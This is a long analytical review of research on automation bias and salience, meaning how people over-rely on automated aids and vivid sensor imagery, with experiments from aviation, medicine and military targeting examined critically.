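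In their 1998 experiment, Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. During a simulated flight, the computer displayed a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a real fire, according to Aviation Today, yet virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, some pilots remembered seeing confirming indicators that the simulator had not shown.

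A pilot may reasonably prefer losing one engine to risking a fire, so shutting down the engine does not clearly prove bias. The false memories are more troubling, because a pilot who remembers both a message and a second sign of fire will think that two sources agreed. The second sign existed only in his memory, and the message probably prompted it. He would then honestly report more certainty than the evidence supported. However, the pilots may have formed these memories only after acting, in which case the memories would explain their later confidence but not their decision.

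Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors in this experiment, although in other studies novices have been more likely to follow wrong advice. Making some pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but conscientious pilots might do both anyway.

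### How the errors arise

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that people save effort. Checking an aid takes time and concentration, and when the aid is usually right, the check usually changes nothing. People begin to accept the output instead of checking it, and they turn their attention to tasks that aren't automated. If the aid then fails without raising an alert, they are no longer watching the instrument that would reveal the problem.

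People may also treat the aid as a colleague who shares the responsibility. People often try less hard in groups than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In one experiment that Skitka cites, three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as individuals in detecting brief flashes on a screen. In her own experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. They answered the question after the flights, so some may have been explaining their errors in hindsight.

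If responsibility spreads this way, adding a second person may not help much. Skitka tested this with 144 students, who formed 48 pairs and 48 single-person crews. The students made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each, and the pairs did no better than those working alone. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so the study did not test a dedicated checker. But many reviewers in a targeting process are in a similar position, because they have other work to do and know that someone else has already looked at the file.

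A person who follows wrong advice may not have seen the contrary information, or may have seen it and given it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by giving people the information directly, so that they didn't have to look for it. Across three studies, she told 200 students about a problem in an airliner, a car or a nuclear power plant, what the computer and the gauges each indicated, and how reliable each was. The students then chose which to follow. On a scale from −1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer, the averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04.

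The students had no general preference for the computer when both sources were equally prominent. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people do not look for other evidence, and she warned against aids so salient and "psychologically 'loud'" that people fail to notice anything else. Her conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond her evidence, because students reading a written scenario are not managing a flight and cannot overlook contrary evidence that the experimenter has just pointed out.

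Even people who look at the contrary information can fail to take it in. An operator may open the right display, glance at a reading that contradicts the aid, and continue as if it agreed. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish "weak" automation bias, in which people do not consult the contrary evidence, from "strong" automation bias, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. An operator who looks at the reading without taking it in fits neither description well. A record of his eye movements or mouse clicks would make it look as if he had properly checked.

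Skitka's scenarios also suggested that some commission errors may come from a preference for acting when inaction seems dangerous, which has little to do with machines. In the nuclear power study, half the students read that the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges were normal, and the other half read the reverse. The average was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did, so students tended to follow whichever source called for action. Automated aids usually recommend action, so this preference could lead people to follow them even when they are wrong. A system that nominates targets also recommends action, and an officer might follow it out of fear of letting an attacker escape rather than trust in the software.

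The word "over-reliance" can mislead because these errors have so many possible causes. Alberdi (2009) argues that the word suggests a misunderstanding of how the errors arise, and that the usual responses, training and changes in procedure, do not address all the causes. For example, a faint object in a dark image may be hard for both the software and the analyst to detect. If both miss it, the analyst might have missed it even without the software.

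### An attentional model

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined many of these findings in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both result from how people allocate attention. In their model, a person's initial tendency to monitor a system less closely depends on her traits and on how reliable and consistent the system has been. Whether she acts on that tendency depends on the situation, especially on how many other tasks she has to attend to. If she does, she looks at fewer sources or looks less carefully, and so knows less about what is happening.

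As long as the aid is right, nothing goes wrong, so the operator concludes that checking was unnecessary and checks even less. When the aid eventually fails, she makes an omission error if it gives no warning and a commission error if it gives wrong advice. If she discovers the failure, she trusts the aid less and starts checking again, at least for a while.

The model explains why a consistently accurate aid can make people more likely to miss its failures. They have seldom seen it fail, and almost every check has confirmed its output. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and two colleagues found that people missed more failures of an automated monitoring system when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, because variation gave them a reason to keep watching.

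A more accurate aid often reduces the total number of errors even when its users catch a smaller share of its failures. If an aid fails 10 times in 100 and its users catch 70 per cent of the failures, 3 errors remain. If a better aid fails twice in 100 and its users catch 10 per cent of the failures, 1.8 errors remain. But if the better aid fails 4 times in 100, for instance because conditions have changed since testing, 3.6 errors remain, more than with the worse aid.

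The model also implies a particular danger in targeting, because people start checking carefully again only when they discover that the aid was wrong, and after a strike they may not find out until late. Until then, an analyst could approve many false identifications while every report she receives suggests that the system works.

### Workload and the difficulty of checking

Early research treated automation bias mainly as a problem of multitasking. In a 2012 review of clinical software, Kate Goddard and colleagues proposed that time pressure and heavy workloads make people rely on automated advice. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people relied on automation more when short of time and another in which they relied on it less.

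Automation bias can also occur without a heavy workload. In a 2017 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found it in people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer in a scan or interpreting an electrocardiogram. They suggested that it depends on how difficult the advice is to verify. A person can confirm at a glance that a gauge is in its red zone, but confirming that software has correctly identified a man as a fighter may mean reading his messages in the original language, tracing who used the phone and finding out where each piece of information came from.

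People check less when checking is difficult. Difficulty can also make it reasonable to rely more on the system, if a mistake would do little harm. In targeting the possible harm is large, so difficulty rarely justifies skipping the check. More often, it is a reason to allow more time or to treat the identification as unverified.

### Errors with a modern AI aid

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias among specialists who used a current kind of AI program. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first without the program and then, after a two-week break, with its predictions. In each session, the experts had a time limit for half the images.

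The AI improved the experts' performance overall but also produced automation bias at a rate of about 7 per cent. The researchers measured this by counting the correct estimates that experts abandoned after the AI gave a wrong one. Goddard and colleagues found similar rates, of 6 to 11 per cent, in other medical fields. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgment 26 per cent more likely. If that is a relative increase, a doctor who would err 20 times in 100 without the aid would err about 25 times with wrong advice.

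Counting the correct answers that experts abandoned after seeing the AI's advice is better than counting all errors, because those experts had already reached the right answer without help. But experts would probably have changed some estimates on a second viewing even without the AI, and the experiment had no second unaided session to measure how many. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct answers more often, but it pushed their estimates further from the truth when they did.

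The AI's prediction influenced the experts' final estimates almost as much as their own first estimates did. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a figure one has already seen. Moray and Inagaki's objection also applies here. Someone who receives an independent second estimate about as good as her own should give the two roughly equal weight, so the near-equal weighting shows bias only if the AI was less accurate than the expert or tended to make the same mistakes.

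Experts relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or were more confident when working alone, and relied on it more if they were more confident while using it. The experiment does not show whether this confidence led to the reliance or resulted from it. If the AI's advice made the experts surer, their confidence was not independent support for that advice.

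## Experiments on machine advice in military tasks

Experiments on military tasks have produced mixed results on whether people judging targets defer to machines. In some, participants reversed most of the decisions that a machine's advice contradicted, while in others the advice made no measurable difference. Much of this variation comes from differences in what participants could check for themselves and in how the researchers counted deference.

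### Early experiments on targeting aids

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, for instance towards an enemy missile launcher that had just begun transmitting. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, too many for an operator to compare unaided. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain mapped the steps in choosing which missile to redirect, to see which steps software could take over. They thought software could rule out missiles with too little fuel or the wrong warhead, because this only requires applying fixed rules. They were wary of letting it choose the best of the remaining missiles, because an operator may know things that the software cannot take into account, such as an intelligence forecast that another target is about to appear.

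Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students about 90 minutes of training, then had them choose missiles using a printed table of data. One version of the table also had icons marking the computer's suggestions. They concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve performance and that the suggestions could lead to automation bias, so their design kept automation of the retargeting decision to a minimum. Results from students working on paper are weak evidence of how trained operators would use a live system.

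Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in two sets of experiments on a task close to an imagery analyst's work. In the first, published in 2002, nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked for camouflaged soldiers in images of terrain, with help from either an automated aid or a human one. The students tended to rely on themselves. They favoured the automated aid over the human one in questionnaires, but in practice they were more likely to neglect it when they should have used it. The researchers attributed this to people expecting machines to be almost perfect, which makes a machine's mistakes stand out. In the second set, published in 2003, people who had seen an aid make mistakes distrusted even a reliable one, unless they knew why it might err.

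Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman showed in 2007 that how much an aid's errors harm performance depends on what the aid does. Eighteen people paired enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them in a simulated "sensor to shooter" task. One aid only set out the relevant information, while three others recommended pairings with varying directness. The aids were right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

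Correct output from the aids sped up decisions. When an aid that was usually right made a mistake, people lost more accuracy if it recommended a pairing than if it only supplied information. With the less reliable aids, both kinds of mistake reduced accuracy. A likely reason is that people given only information still have to compare the options and may notice an error as they do, whereas a recommendation lets them skip the comparison. The sample was small, but the result supports Cummings and Guerlain's decision to let software narrow the choice without making it.

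### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practiced on five images with feedback, then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more, in which part of the aircraft was hidden.

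Participants gave an answer and then, for most images, received advice and could change their answer. The survey attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so it was right about half the time regardless of the description.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. Reliance on the AI also depended on people's general trust in AI, the difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser.

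The index of AI background combined knowledge with familiarity and experience, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of its knowledge questions correctly. The upper end of the curve therefore mostly represents people who had used AI or heard a lot about it, rather than people who had shown they understood it. The survey is only weak evidence that teaching people about AI would protect them, because people who chose to learn about AI may have differed in other ways.

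Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to think that the military personnel who identify aircraft would perform differently from the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested that assumption by giving the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

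| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice in the easier rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled probability of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds for these figures, because in the harder ones the image sometimes hid a feature completely and nobody could verify the advice. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the trials with AI advice in those rounds, including those in which the advice was right. Since about half the advice was wrong, counting only the wrong-advice trials roughly doubles both figures. The modelled rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from 870 wrong-advice trials, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. These rates are close to double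 the original figures, so the adjustment made little difference.

#### What the cadets' aversion figure measures

The 44.4 and 45.1 per cent figures are also shares of all trials with AI advice in the easier rounds. Kahn and colleagues call them rates of algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But if the advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, 229 rejections would mean that they turned down nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice.

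More plausibly, most of these cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each saw five easier images, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 trials with AI advice. The actual total was 516, which is close enough that it must include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

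The similar percentages therefore don't show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to good advice. The cadets scored better in practice, so they probably made fewer mistakes for the advice to correct. If so, they could have been more willing than civilians to accept a correction when they needed one, despite the similar percentages. A proper measure of aversion would count only the trials in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

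#### Whether military training explains the difference

The finding that cadets switched to wrong advice less often is more secure, although it depends on only 20 such errors. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the modelled rates are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians. It is less clear that the difference shows better judgment about AI, because the cadets were also better at the task itself. On the five practice images, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, which is close to guessing when there are only two possible answers. A person who is guessing loses nothing on average by adopting advice that is right half the time. The difference in switching remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five images are a crude measure of skill.

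The groups also differed in nationality, and 72 per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had come into everyday use. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. The first point shows that the task was equally difficult in both years, but not that people were equally willing to trust an AI. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the reverse was true of the civilians. The cadets may have learned that scepticism at West Point, picked it up from the news by 2025, or had it before they enrolled.

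Kahn and colleagues believe that West Point's training, including its teaching about AI, probably helped, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Once they accounted for other differences, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. However, they tested only for a steady rise or fall with AI background, so they could have missed the curved relationship that Horowitz and Kahn found.

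Cadets also lack the experience of serving officers who have worked for months with the same system under orders to produce targets quickly. The participants volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, and a wrong answer in the 12-minute survey harmed nobody. Real stakes could make officers check more carefully, or make them more eager to share responsibility with a machine. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice could not revise their answers.

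The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested as when it said the adviser was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst made little difference to either group, so some of what looks like deference to machines may be ordinary willingness to take advice.

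### Random advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference. They tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight images of places for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One place then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked as containing enemies or civilians.

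Participants gave an answer, rated their confidence, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to launch a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but the researchers did not tell participants that its advice was random or whether their own answers had been right.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
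| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answers about 98 per cent of the time, so they were not simply changing them at random. Less confident participants were more likely to reverse their answers when it disagreed. In the laboratory, those who did so had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Those who switched were no more confident afterwards, which suggests that they followed the robot while still doubting the answer. Participants were more likely to switch when their first answer had been wrong and less likely when they had first identified the target as civilian, so they did not follow the robot blindly.

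People who doubt their own memory and believe an adviser is better than they are should follow the adviser. Online participants rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9. Their mistake was overrating the robot, and they had little chance of correcting it. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time, with errors independent of the participant's, would have disagreed with someone who was right 72 per cent of the time in about four of the 12 rounds. The robot in the experiment gave random advice and disagreed in six, a difference that would be hard to notice.

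Jovchevski and colleagues would probably not count most of these reversals as automation bias, because participants could check the robot's advice only against their own memory. The random advice still reduced accuracy substantially in both experiments.

Holbrook and colleagues did not compare the robot with a human adviser, so their results do not show that a machine's advice has more influence than a person's. The effect did not require a humanlike robot. Online, participants reversed 65 per cent of the answers that a plain machine disputed in a text box, compared with 68 per cent for a humanlike robot that spoke and gestured. The researchers stress that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets, and they call for tests on people with military experience.

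### AI labels on video of possible attackers

An experiment with 81 Australian trainee officers used a more realistic task and found no measurable deference. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had the trainees act as gunners protecting colleagues with a remotely controlled weapon. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds showing a person approaching with either a weapon or a harmless object, and decided for each clip whether to shoot. They had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

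The researchers added labels to some of the clips to imitate software that recognizes objects. They made some labels right and others wrong. The first 54 cadets watched clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected that the weapons had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the footage for another 27 cadets. The labels again had no significant effect.

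| Share of correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred footage | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

In one series of clips, the person held either a rifle or an unusually shaped camera. When the person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the researchers' model gives a 94 per cent probability of a correct decision with the rifle, but only 32 per cent with the camera. By that estimate, cadets shot most of the people holding the camera in these conditions, even in clear footage. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write elsewhere that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

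A correct label on the camera should have prevented many of those mistakes. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a journal article on the same experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes enough to give the labels no significant weight. They point out that both supporters and critics of battlefield AI assume soldiers will pay attention to it. The cadets' answers after each clip fit this explanation, because most felt they had made the right decision whether the label was correct, wrong or absent, and even when their decision was wrong.

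Many cadets also said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing the first mistake, much as Dzindolet's students had. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues present this as a sign that trust in AI is fragile. It was also a sensible response to labels that were wrong about half the time, so the result gives little indication of how cadets would treat a system that seldom made mistakes.

The experiment was also too small to rule out substantial effects. For the blurred clips with a rifle, the model's estimate of correct decisions was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label. Wrong labels are unlikely to help, so this difference may well be due to chance. If chance can produce a 17-point difference, the experiment could easily miss a real effect of several points.

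### Why the results differ

Differences in accuracy do not support task difficulty as an explanation for the disagreement between these results. Participants in Holbrook's laboratory were right 72 per cent of the time before receiving the robot's advice, and they reversed most of the answers it contradicted. Australian cadets who saw no labels were right 78 per cent of the time in clear footage and 67 per cent in blurred footage, and adding labels had little effect.

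Perceived difficulty is a better explanation. People seem to defer to machine advice when they feel unsure, which is not always when they are most likely to be wrong. Holbrook's participants gave their first answers an average confidence of about 55 out of 100, while most of the Australian cadets felt they had decided correctly. A cadet who mistakes a camera for a rifle may find the decision easy and so have no reason to consult the label that would correct him.

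The Australian cadets could also compare a label with the object in front of them. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image shown for less than a second, so the robot's opinion was the only new evidence. The easier rounds of the aircraft task were closer to the Australian experiment because the image contained enough information to determine the answer, although participants had only seconds to use it.

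#### How the researchers counted

Part of the difference comes from the denominators. Holbrook and colleagues calculated their reversal rates only from rounds in which the robot disagreed with the participant. The modelled rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent in the aircraft experiment cover all trials with wrong advice, including those in which the participant had already made the same mistake and so could not switch to it.

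A fairer comparison would use only trials in which wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer. If participants were as accurate in the easier rounds as they had been in practice, the civilians abandoned about 35 per cent of their correct answers (18.2 divided by 0.52) and the cadets about 11 per cent (8.3 divided by 0.77). These rough estimates suggest that the civilians in the aircraft experiment were closer to Holbrook's participants than the published figures imply.

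Both of these experiments recorded a first answer before giving advice, so their data can show when a person abandoned a correct judgment. The Australian experiment recorded no first answers, so its data allow a comparison of labelled and unlabelled clips but do not show which cadets a wrong label misled or a correct label helped. If similar numbers of cadets were misled and helped, the overall effect would be close to zero.

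Asking people for a first answer may also change how they respond to advice. If the machine disagrees, they may be reluctant to contradict themselves, or they may develop doubts they would not otherwise have had. Targeting software can show a label together with the image, as in the Australian clips, so an analyst may never form an independent judgment. The label could then influence what the analyst thinks he sees without causing a change of answer that an experimenter could count.

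#### The kind of question and the accuracy of the advice

People may also accept a machine's advice about facts more readily than its advice about right and wrong. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a machine could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant with a robot adviser described following it blindly, but people who defer to advice may still explain the decision as their own. Wariness of moral advice may offer little protection in targeting, where the moral decision depends on a factual one. Most of Holbrook's participants who accepted the robot's identification of a place as enemy or civilian then made the missile decision that followed from it.

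The three recent experiments that measured decisions all used advice that was right only about half the time. Armed forces would be unlikely to keep such an inaccurate system, and Parasuraman's 1993 experiment indicated that people are more likely to miss the failures of a consistently accurate aid. Rovira's experiment also suggests that wrong recommendations can be harmful when they come from an aid that is usually right. The small effects in the Australian and West Point experiments are therefore weak evidence that officers would resist a good system's occasional mistakes.

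The results also suggest that analysts' deference to a machine will vary with the kind of claim it produces. An analyst who sees the label "rifle" on a clear image can check it against the object, as the Australian cadets could, and may well ignore a wrong label. But nothing in the image can confirm or refute a score of seven out of ten for a man's membership of an armed group, so an analyst given that score is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. Nobody has tested this comparison directly with serving analysts, but it suggests that machine advice may have the most influence on questions of identity and function, which are the hardest to answer from sensor data.

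## Salience: how sensor imagery draws attention from other information

A plain video feed can mislead a commander even though it contains no recommendation to defer to, because the commander may watch the screen and leave a more informative message unread. The video is then more salient than the message. Krebs uses the psychologist E. Tory Higgins's definition of salient features as those that "draw, grab, or hold attention relative to alternative features". She cites research showing that colourful, moving and distinctive images do this most.

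### Salience, relevance and reliability

Information can be salient without being relevant (bearing on the question at hand) or reliable (coming from a source that is usually right). A column of smoke in a drone video catches the eye at once but has little bearing on whether a family lives next door. A typed note from a patrol that spoke to the neighbours may settle that question but is easy to miss on a crowded screen.

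Suppose an officer thinks a building is equally likely to be a weapons store or an ordinary warehouse. Live video shows trucks coming and going at night, which is 1.5 times as likely at a weapons store as at an ordinary warehouse. A written report from an aid agency says the building holds supplies for clinics, and such a report is ten times as likely if the building is an ordinary warehouse. The video alone raises the odds of a weapons store from 1 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they give odds of 1.5 to 10, a probability of 13 per cent. An officer who is too absorbed in the video to read the report will be 47 percentage points too sure, even though she has interpreted the video correctly.

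Her mistake is not automation bias, because no machine has given her a conclusion to accept. Automation bias can occur without a striking image, as when an analyst accepts a label in small grey type without checking it. Salience and automation bias combine when software draws a flashing red box around a truck, because the box both attracts attention and presents a conclusion about the truck.

Salience is often useful. Fire alarms, for example, are loud because a fire deserves attention. Salience causes errors only when the most noticeable information is not the most important to the decision.

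### Krebs's three kinds of problem

Krebs divides the problems of aerial imagery into technical, cognitive and human-technical ones. Technical problems come from the sensor and exist no matter who is watching. Cognitive problems are general weaknesses of judgment that also affect people reading text. She lists confirmation bias, anchoring, representativeness (assigning someone to a category because he resembles its typical members) and availability (overestimating the likelihood of whatever comes easily to mind).

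Krebs counts salience, automation bias and what she calls objectification among the "human-technical" problems, which arise or get worse when people work with machines. She argues that a view from above hides many differences between people and encourages viewers to sort them into ready-made categories such as "civilian" and "combatant". She also warns that crews who depend on a sensor can lose the skill of judging a situation without it, which leaves them badly prepared if it fails.

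Krebs acknowledges that these categories overlap. She describes salience as a general cognitive bias that imagery intensifies. In her account, technical limits leave gaps in the information, viewers fill those gaps with their own interpretations, and their interaction with the machine further affects the result. The categories still help in deciding what to fix. A sharper camera would help with a technical problem, but it could make a salience problem worse by making the pictures more compelling. Krebs does not estimate how much each kind of problem contributes to mistaken strikes.

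She argues that information outside the frame "becomes secondary and unseen", and that viewers stop taking it into account even when they could learn about it in another way.

### What the picture leaves out

If a family entered a house before the drone arrived, the video may show only a quiet house. Suppose the probability that the house is occupied is 50 per cent, and that somebody in an occupied house comes outside in only one night-time hour in ten. An hour of video with nobody in it then lowers that probability only to 47 per cent. If somebody came out in eight daytime hours in ten, an hour without anyone would lower it to 17 per cent. The two videos could look equally empty, so the viewer has to know how people in the area usually behave to judge how likely it is that the house is occupied.

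The frame also covers a limited area, which shrinks as the operator zooms in. A camera pointing straight down from 5 kilometres with a field of view 2 degrees wide shows ground about 175 metres across. At half a degree, the view is about 44 metres across and, if the frame keeps its shape, covers one-sixteenth of the area. A child running at 4 metres a second could get from the edge of that frame to its centre in less than six seconds. Krebs suggests that zooming in may have kept the drone team in the 2014 Gaza beach strike from seeing four other children, whom the missiles injured.

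Experiments with pilots' displays also suggest that a narrow field of view makes other aircraft harder to detect. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, cite a 1994 contest in which pairs of people competed to spot each other's simulated aircraft first. In each pair, one person wore a helmet display with a 60-degree field of view and the other sat inside a projection dome. The people in the dome detected aircraft faster and more accurately.

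Infrared cameras work in the dark but do not record colour. Armed forces and aid workers use colour to mark protected places, most importantly with the red cross. In 2015, an American aircrew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Krebs notes in Articles of War that the crew's infrared equipment could not show the red of the cross on the hospital.

Crews often rely on infrared to detect people at night, but a thermal camera pointed at a house records the temperature of its walls and roof, so the image can look the same whether ten people are asleep inside or none. Video without sound also leaves out clues such as music or children's voices, which would help to distinguish a wedding from a meeting of fighters when the men gathering in a courtyard may look much the same from above.

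Viewers cannot see these gaps, because a video frame always looks full. While the moving picture occupies their attention, they also have to remember what the sensor cannot record.

### Commanders who watched the video

The most direct evidence that imagery displaces other information comes from emergency management. In *Seeing is believing?*, McGuirl, Sarter and Woods (2008) tested eight incident commanders, who direct the response to fires and similar emergencies, on a simulated fire at a petrochemical plant. The commanders had simulated live drone video as well as more traditional sources such as spoken and written messages.

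The researchers designed the exercise to test whether the commanders relied too heavily on the video. Nearly all of the commanders missed some important changes that did not appear in the video but were available from the other sources. They also searched less of the available data and considered fewer explanations of what was happening. McGuirl and colleagues concluded that the commanders trusted the imagery too much.

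Krebs cites this experiment as evidence of both salience and automation bias, because she counts the video as automated, computer-generated data. Salience seems the better description, since video of a burning tank includes no automated judgment of how serious the fire is or what to do about it. But trust in the video could also have contributed. Commanders might search less data because the video holds their attention or because they believe it shows everything important, so the reduced search does not show which process was at work.

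The finding is also less certain than its frequent citation might suggest. The journal article *Effects of Real-time Imaging on Decision-Making in a Simulated Incident Command Task* (2009) describes the same eight commanders, so it is not a replication. If "nearly all" means seven of the eight, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all commanders who would miss such changes is about 47 to almost 100 per cent.

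Krebs writes that the researchers found a correlation between aerial imagery and poorer decisions. However, all eight commanders had the video, so the exercise does not show how many of the changes they would have missed without it. People managing a fire under pressure overlook messages even without video. The experiment is good evidence that experienced decision-makers with live video can miss important information from other sources, but weaker evidence that the video was the cause.

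### Video on patrol

*Close Target Reconnaissance* (2017), by Tal Oron-Gilad and Yisrael Parmet, describes an experiment that did include a comparison group. Each of 22 men walked a 2-kilometre route through a military training site built to resemble a town, where they encountered civilians, moving and stationary suspects, and improvised bombs. All of them had a route map on a handheld display that they raised to one eye. One group could also see images on it from an unmanned ground vehicle 20 to 50 metres ahead.

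The researchers analysed the men's decisions using the OODA loop, a military model that divides a decision into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The men with the video were slower to orient themselves and to respond to threats. They also reported a higher workload, more frustration and more difficulty paying attention to their surroundings.

This result shows that an extra source of accurate information can slow people down, but not that the video made them more likely to misidentify anyone. The salience of the images may not have caused the delay, since raising a device to one eye takes time and partly blocks the view, whatever is on its screen. Oron-Gilad and Parmet attribute part of the difficulty to the novelty of the technology and how they introduced it, so practice or a better display might have reduced the delay.

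The patrol experiment also resembles only some military work. A soldier on foot has to choose between watching the screen and watching the street, where the danger is. An analyst at a desk divides her attention among the video, other screens, messages and colleagues. Krebs cites another experiment, by Laura Marusich and colleagues, that is closer to the analyst's situation. They found that giving command staff more information, even if it was accurate and relevant to the task, did not always improve their decisions and could reduce their situational awareness.

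### Marked targets and missed ones

Yeh, Wickens and their colleagues studied a narrower form of salience, in which a display marks one object in a scene. In a 1998 experiment, they projected hilly terrain onto the walls around each participant and used glasses to imitate a helmet display that adds symbols to the wearer's view. Eight of the 16 participants were civilians, and the other eight were Army personnel, most of whom worked with officer cadets.

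In each trial, participants searched for a tank, a soldier or a land mine. For every tank and half of the mines, an arrow pointed towards the target and changed into a "lock-on" symbol when the target came into view. The display never marked soldiers. In one trial in ten, a nuclear device also appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The display never marked the device either, but the researchers had told participants that reporting it took priority, and it contrasted more strongly with the background than the other targets did.

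The marks helped participants find mines much faster, and participants found almost all of the tanks and soldiers. They found 72 per cent of the nuclear devices that appeared near an unmarked soldier, but only 53 per cent of those near a marked tank. Participants often reported the tank instead of the device, even though the device was the most important object in the scene and stood out most from the terrain.

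Rarity probably explains more of the misses than the marks do. Participants missed 28 per cent of the devices even when nothing nearby was marked, and the marks could have added at most the difference of 19 percentage points. The marks may not account for all of that difference. The display marked every tank and no soldiers, so the tanks may have attracted more attention for other reasons, such as their shape.

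Participants could also report only one object in each trial. The arrow led them quickly to the tank, and reporting it ended the search. Finding an unmarked soldier took longer, which gave them more time to come across the device. Some participants may therefore have missed the device because they stopped searching too soon, rather than because they looked at it without noticing it. An analyst could make either mistake in targeting, for example by no longer examining an image once she has found the launcher that the software marked.

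#### How much is salience and how much is trust

An arrow attracts attention, but it also indicates that, according to the machine, a target lies in that direction. Missing the nuclear device because the display did not mark it fits the definition of an omission error, so the experiment does not separate the effect of salience from that of automation bias.

A later experiment by Yeh and Wickens partly separates the two. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), they had 16 military personnel fly a simulated drone and search for camouflaged targets. The display's marks were either always right or right 75 per cent of the time. As before, the marks helped participants find the targets they expected and drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the marks were less reliable.

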